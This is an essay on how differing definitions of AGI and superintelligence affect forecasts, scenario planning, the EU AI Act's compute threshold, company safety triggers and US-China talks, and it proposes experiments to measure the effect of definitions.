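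Putting a number in the question leaves less room for interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, describes a pilot study that asked about the chance of AI making as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among AI forecasting specialists and 8 percent among superforecasters. When forecasters were asked to assume that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long projects, estimates rose to 18 percent, presumably among the superforecasters, since the specialists were already above that. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been about how soon AI would be able to do such projects. The study is small, but it suggests that looking for the earlier event on which experts disagree is a way to make progress on such disagreements.

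More discussion does not necessarily reduce disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments about AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially. New evidence can also take a long time to bring forecasters closer together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted what AI would achieve in 2025 about equally well, and the slight advantage of those with later dates was not statistically significant. People in the two groups could agree on the meaning of AGI and on next year's test scores, and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

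People can also agree on a forecast and want different policies. As Sarma and his colleagues point out, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently. The labour minister and the finance minister in our example might both accept a 30 percent chance of mass redundancies by 2035. The labour minister would start retraining people now, but the finance minister would wait because he fears wasting money more than acting late. A more precise term for the redundancies would not resolve their disagreement.

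### Scenario sets with similar labels

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in July 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges them by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the most advanced systems. It follows each story to 2029 and gives it alternative endings. The table compares scenarios by what AI can do at the end of each story, although scenario writers choose memorable labels that make it tempting to match them by name. It places three of the five, including one that involves self-improving AI, next to the UK and OECD scenarios. The matches are approximate.

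| What AI can do by 2029 or 2030 | UK government | OECD | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little more than in 2025; unreliable on long tasks | None | Stalled | The Plateau, first ending |
| Many digital tasks, as well as a competent assistant; struggles with open-ended work | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Slowed | The Plateau, second ending; Big AI |
| Most of a remote worker's job, including projects of a month | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Continued | None of the two told in detail here |
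| Better than experts at nearly all mental work | Take-Off | Accelerated | Rapid take-off through self-improving AI |

Suppose a minister asks her department to prepare for "a slowdown in AI". An official using the OECD scenarios could choose the stalled class, in which progress stops near the level of October 2025. An official using the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues would choose The Plateau, in which progress levels off in late 2026 because developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. A third, using the Government Office for Science scenarios, would choose Slow Burn, in which AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030. All three would have done what she asked, but the third would be planning for far more capable systems than the first.

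The Plateau also contains two futures with different technology, and an official who had read only the title would not expect the breakthrough in the second. In the first ending, a leading company's enormous training run in 2027 brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but people keep using the cheap, familiar tools they already have. In the second, the same training run succeeds, and the new system works reliably for much longer. A rival publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small firms and local governments.

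"Big AI" is a scenario about power rather than ability. A few American companies control the best systems because nobody else can afford the computing power. Their agents do complicated work but still need human supervision, so the scenario might also fit between the second and third rows. In the UK set, Transformation Economy has a similar concentration of power, but its AI needs much less supervision.

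A table matching scenarios by capability would have prevented most of these misunderstandings without renaming any scenario. Officials could add the capability level in brackets whenever they mention a scenario. But the table compares only capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are in the same cell, and a department that treated them as interchangeable would overlook the attacks through open models in Open Frontier.

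Reports that share sources can still use different labels. According to the OECD page on the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues, their work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK office cites that report in its introduction, but the UK office's lowest level of capability is well above the OECD's. Because the three publications overlap, an idea that appears in all of them does not have the support of three independent opinions.

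### Definitions with legal consequences

An imperfect definition is a bigger problem in a law than in a forecast, because someone who breaks the law may be fined. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared AI researchers' definitions of AI with those in policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while the definitions in policy documents more often compared AI with human thinking or behaviour.

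A technical definition of AI covers much of the software already in use, while a comparison with people fits machines that may come later. Krafft and colleagues worried that this difference would lead regulators to focus too much on hypothetical systems and too little on existing ones. For example, if a labour ministry promised an appeal against decisions by "machines that think like humans", the promise might not cover a simple scoring program that already stops people's benefits. The study documents a difference in language but does not show that it led any government to neglect a problem. The study also predates ChatGPT, after which comparisons with people no longer applied only to future systems.

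The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates very capable AI without mentioning AGI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that EU legislators built in several steps.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model falls into the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes this when developers used more than 10^25 elementary calculations to train the model. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and how many people and businesses use it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception. If the argument fails, the developer has to test the model,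 reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The legislators thus used capability as the main criterion and computing power as a shortcut. The shortcut is easy to apply. For most language models, the number of training calculations is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the limit. With 120 billion parameters it needs about 1.1 × 10^25 and is over it. Two lawyers who disagree about everything else concerning AI can do this sum and get the same answer.

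People applying the EU's computing limit would agree on whether a model exceeds it, but not necessarily on whether the model is dangerous. In The Plateau, the largest public models have used well over 10^27 calculations by mid-2026, a hundred times the EU limit, yet they still get lost in long tasks. If computing power grows while ability does not, a fixed limit will cover more and more unremarkable models. The Commission can raise the limit, and the definition of high-impact capabilities already moves with the best models. This keeps the law up to date, but a model could leave the category because a rival had improved, without becoming any safer.

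The US Congress used the term AGI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee has to study technologies that could lead to AGI and propose a policy for very advanced systems. Such a committee should choose a definition that suits its purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition that companies can buy the system is sensible for a question about the economy, but it would be a serious mistake for a defence ministry, because the system that matters most might be one that a rival has built and will never sell.

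Companies also write definitions that have consequences. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Because the company wrote that phrase down beforehand, it now has to take a position on whether it applies. It could have avoided this if the policy had only promised caution about powerful AI. But Anthropic wrote the definition and also judges whether its own work meets it.

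Figures in the same review show a weakness in the trigger that Sarma and colleagues tie to AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic rates its research work on six levels of automation, from no AI to full autonomy, and estimates that AI at least "collaborates" in over 90 percent of it. The trigger has therefore already been met at one company if collaboration counts as substantial automation, but not if AI has to work without people. OpenAI instead compares workdays of effort. In November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human effort, so AI accounted for 85 percent of the total. That share is weak evidence of who made the important decisions, and it can't be converted to Anthropic's scale. Planners who want to use this trigger have to choose a level of automation, and should do so before they see the figures.

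### A dialogue with two names

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but in its own statement a day later it called the talks a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

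The governments agreed to talk without agreeing on what to call the talks, which counts against the idea that cooperation has to begin with shared terms. Similarly, the ministries in the earlier example could work together on AGI because nobody insisted on a definition. Each government could also choose the name that suited its audience at home.

The two names could still cause trouble later. An official who takes "superintelligence" literally could say that the talks do not concern the systems of 2026. "AI" covers everything from those systems to spam filters. If the governments leave the scope open, one side might consider an attack by ordinary AI agents a reportable incident while the other does not. The incident channel needs a short list of events to report, such as AI agents breaking into a foreign computer network. Negotiators could write that list without deciding whether the agents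 were superintelligent.

A few days after the talks, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor without defining superintelligence. The definition matters more for what the auditor examines, because a company could limit the audit to systems it considers close to superintelligence. An outsider who objected to that limit would have to dispute the company's use of the word.

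The term was soon also used in the name of an office. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A dramatic term may have helped bring presidents and chief executives into the discussion, though we can't know whether "AI safety" would have worked as well. This is at least evidence that a term can be politically useful long before people agree on what it covers.

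### How to test the claim

None of these cases compares people who shared a definition with similar people who did not. RAND's exercises come closest, since the players' advice varied with their idea of AGI, but the players already held those ideas before the exercises. The surveys do contain a real comparison, because the researchers generally gave different versions of a question to random groups. The results give little support to the view that definitions bring forecasts together. Everyone had a written definition, yet the forecast dates were 69 years apart for two definitions that should have led to nearly the same date.

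AI Impacts could use its next survey to study the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. It could ask one random group about both, and ask a second group the same questions after a short note explaining that machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. If the gap closed only in the second group, it would mostly reflect a misunderstanding that clear wording can correct. If it stayed open, respondents must see a difference between tasks and occupations that the survey team has missed. The year on which the answers converged would also matter, because a move from 2098 to 2042 would affect the ministry's retraining budget very differently from a move from 2042 to 2098. Neither move would prove that the new date was right.

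Measuring the effect on policy requires an experiment with groups that have to agree on something. For example, teams of six, each with officials, company staff and researchers, could have three hours to write a one-page rule on when an AI developer must alert the government. Each team would randomly receive one of three sets of instructions. The first would use "AGI" without defining it, the second would add a full definition, and the third would list specific capabilities, such as shutting down a power grid, instead of using a general term.

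Afterwards, each of the six team members privately reads twenty descriptions of AI systems and marks those the team's rule covers. If *k* members think the rule covers a system, then *k*(6 − *k*) of the team's 15 possible pairs disagree. When the team splits three against three, nine pairs disagree, or 60 percent, and when everyone agrees, none do. The average percentage across the twenty descriptions measures how much disagreement the team's wording has hidden.

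Researchers should also record how many teams finish a rule, since a definition that prevents misunderstandings may also prevent agreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want the field to give up AGI as its goal, would presumably expect the list of capabilities to do best. Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind might expect the full definition to do best. If teams given the undefined term finished the most rules but also had the most hidden disagreement, diplomats' habit of leaving terms undefined and lawyers' habit of defining them would both make sense, at different stages of a negotiation.

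The study would need about 36 teams of each kind, or nearly 650 people in all, to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in hidden disagreement between the two kinds, assuming results typically vary by 15 points from team to team. RAND could start on a smaller scale, because its crisis exercises already bring officials together and end with a recommendation. It would only have to ask the players, before they leave, to mark on their own which systems they thought they had been discussing.
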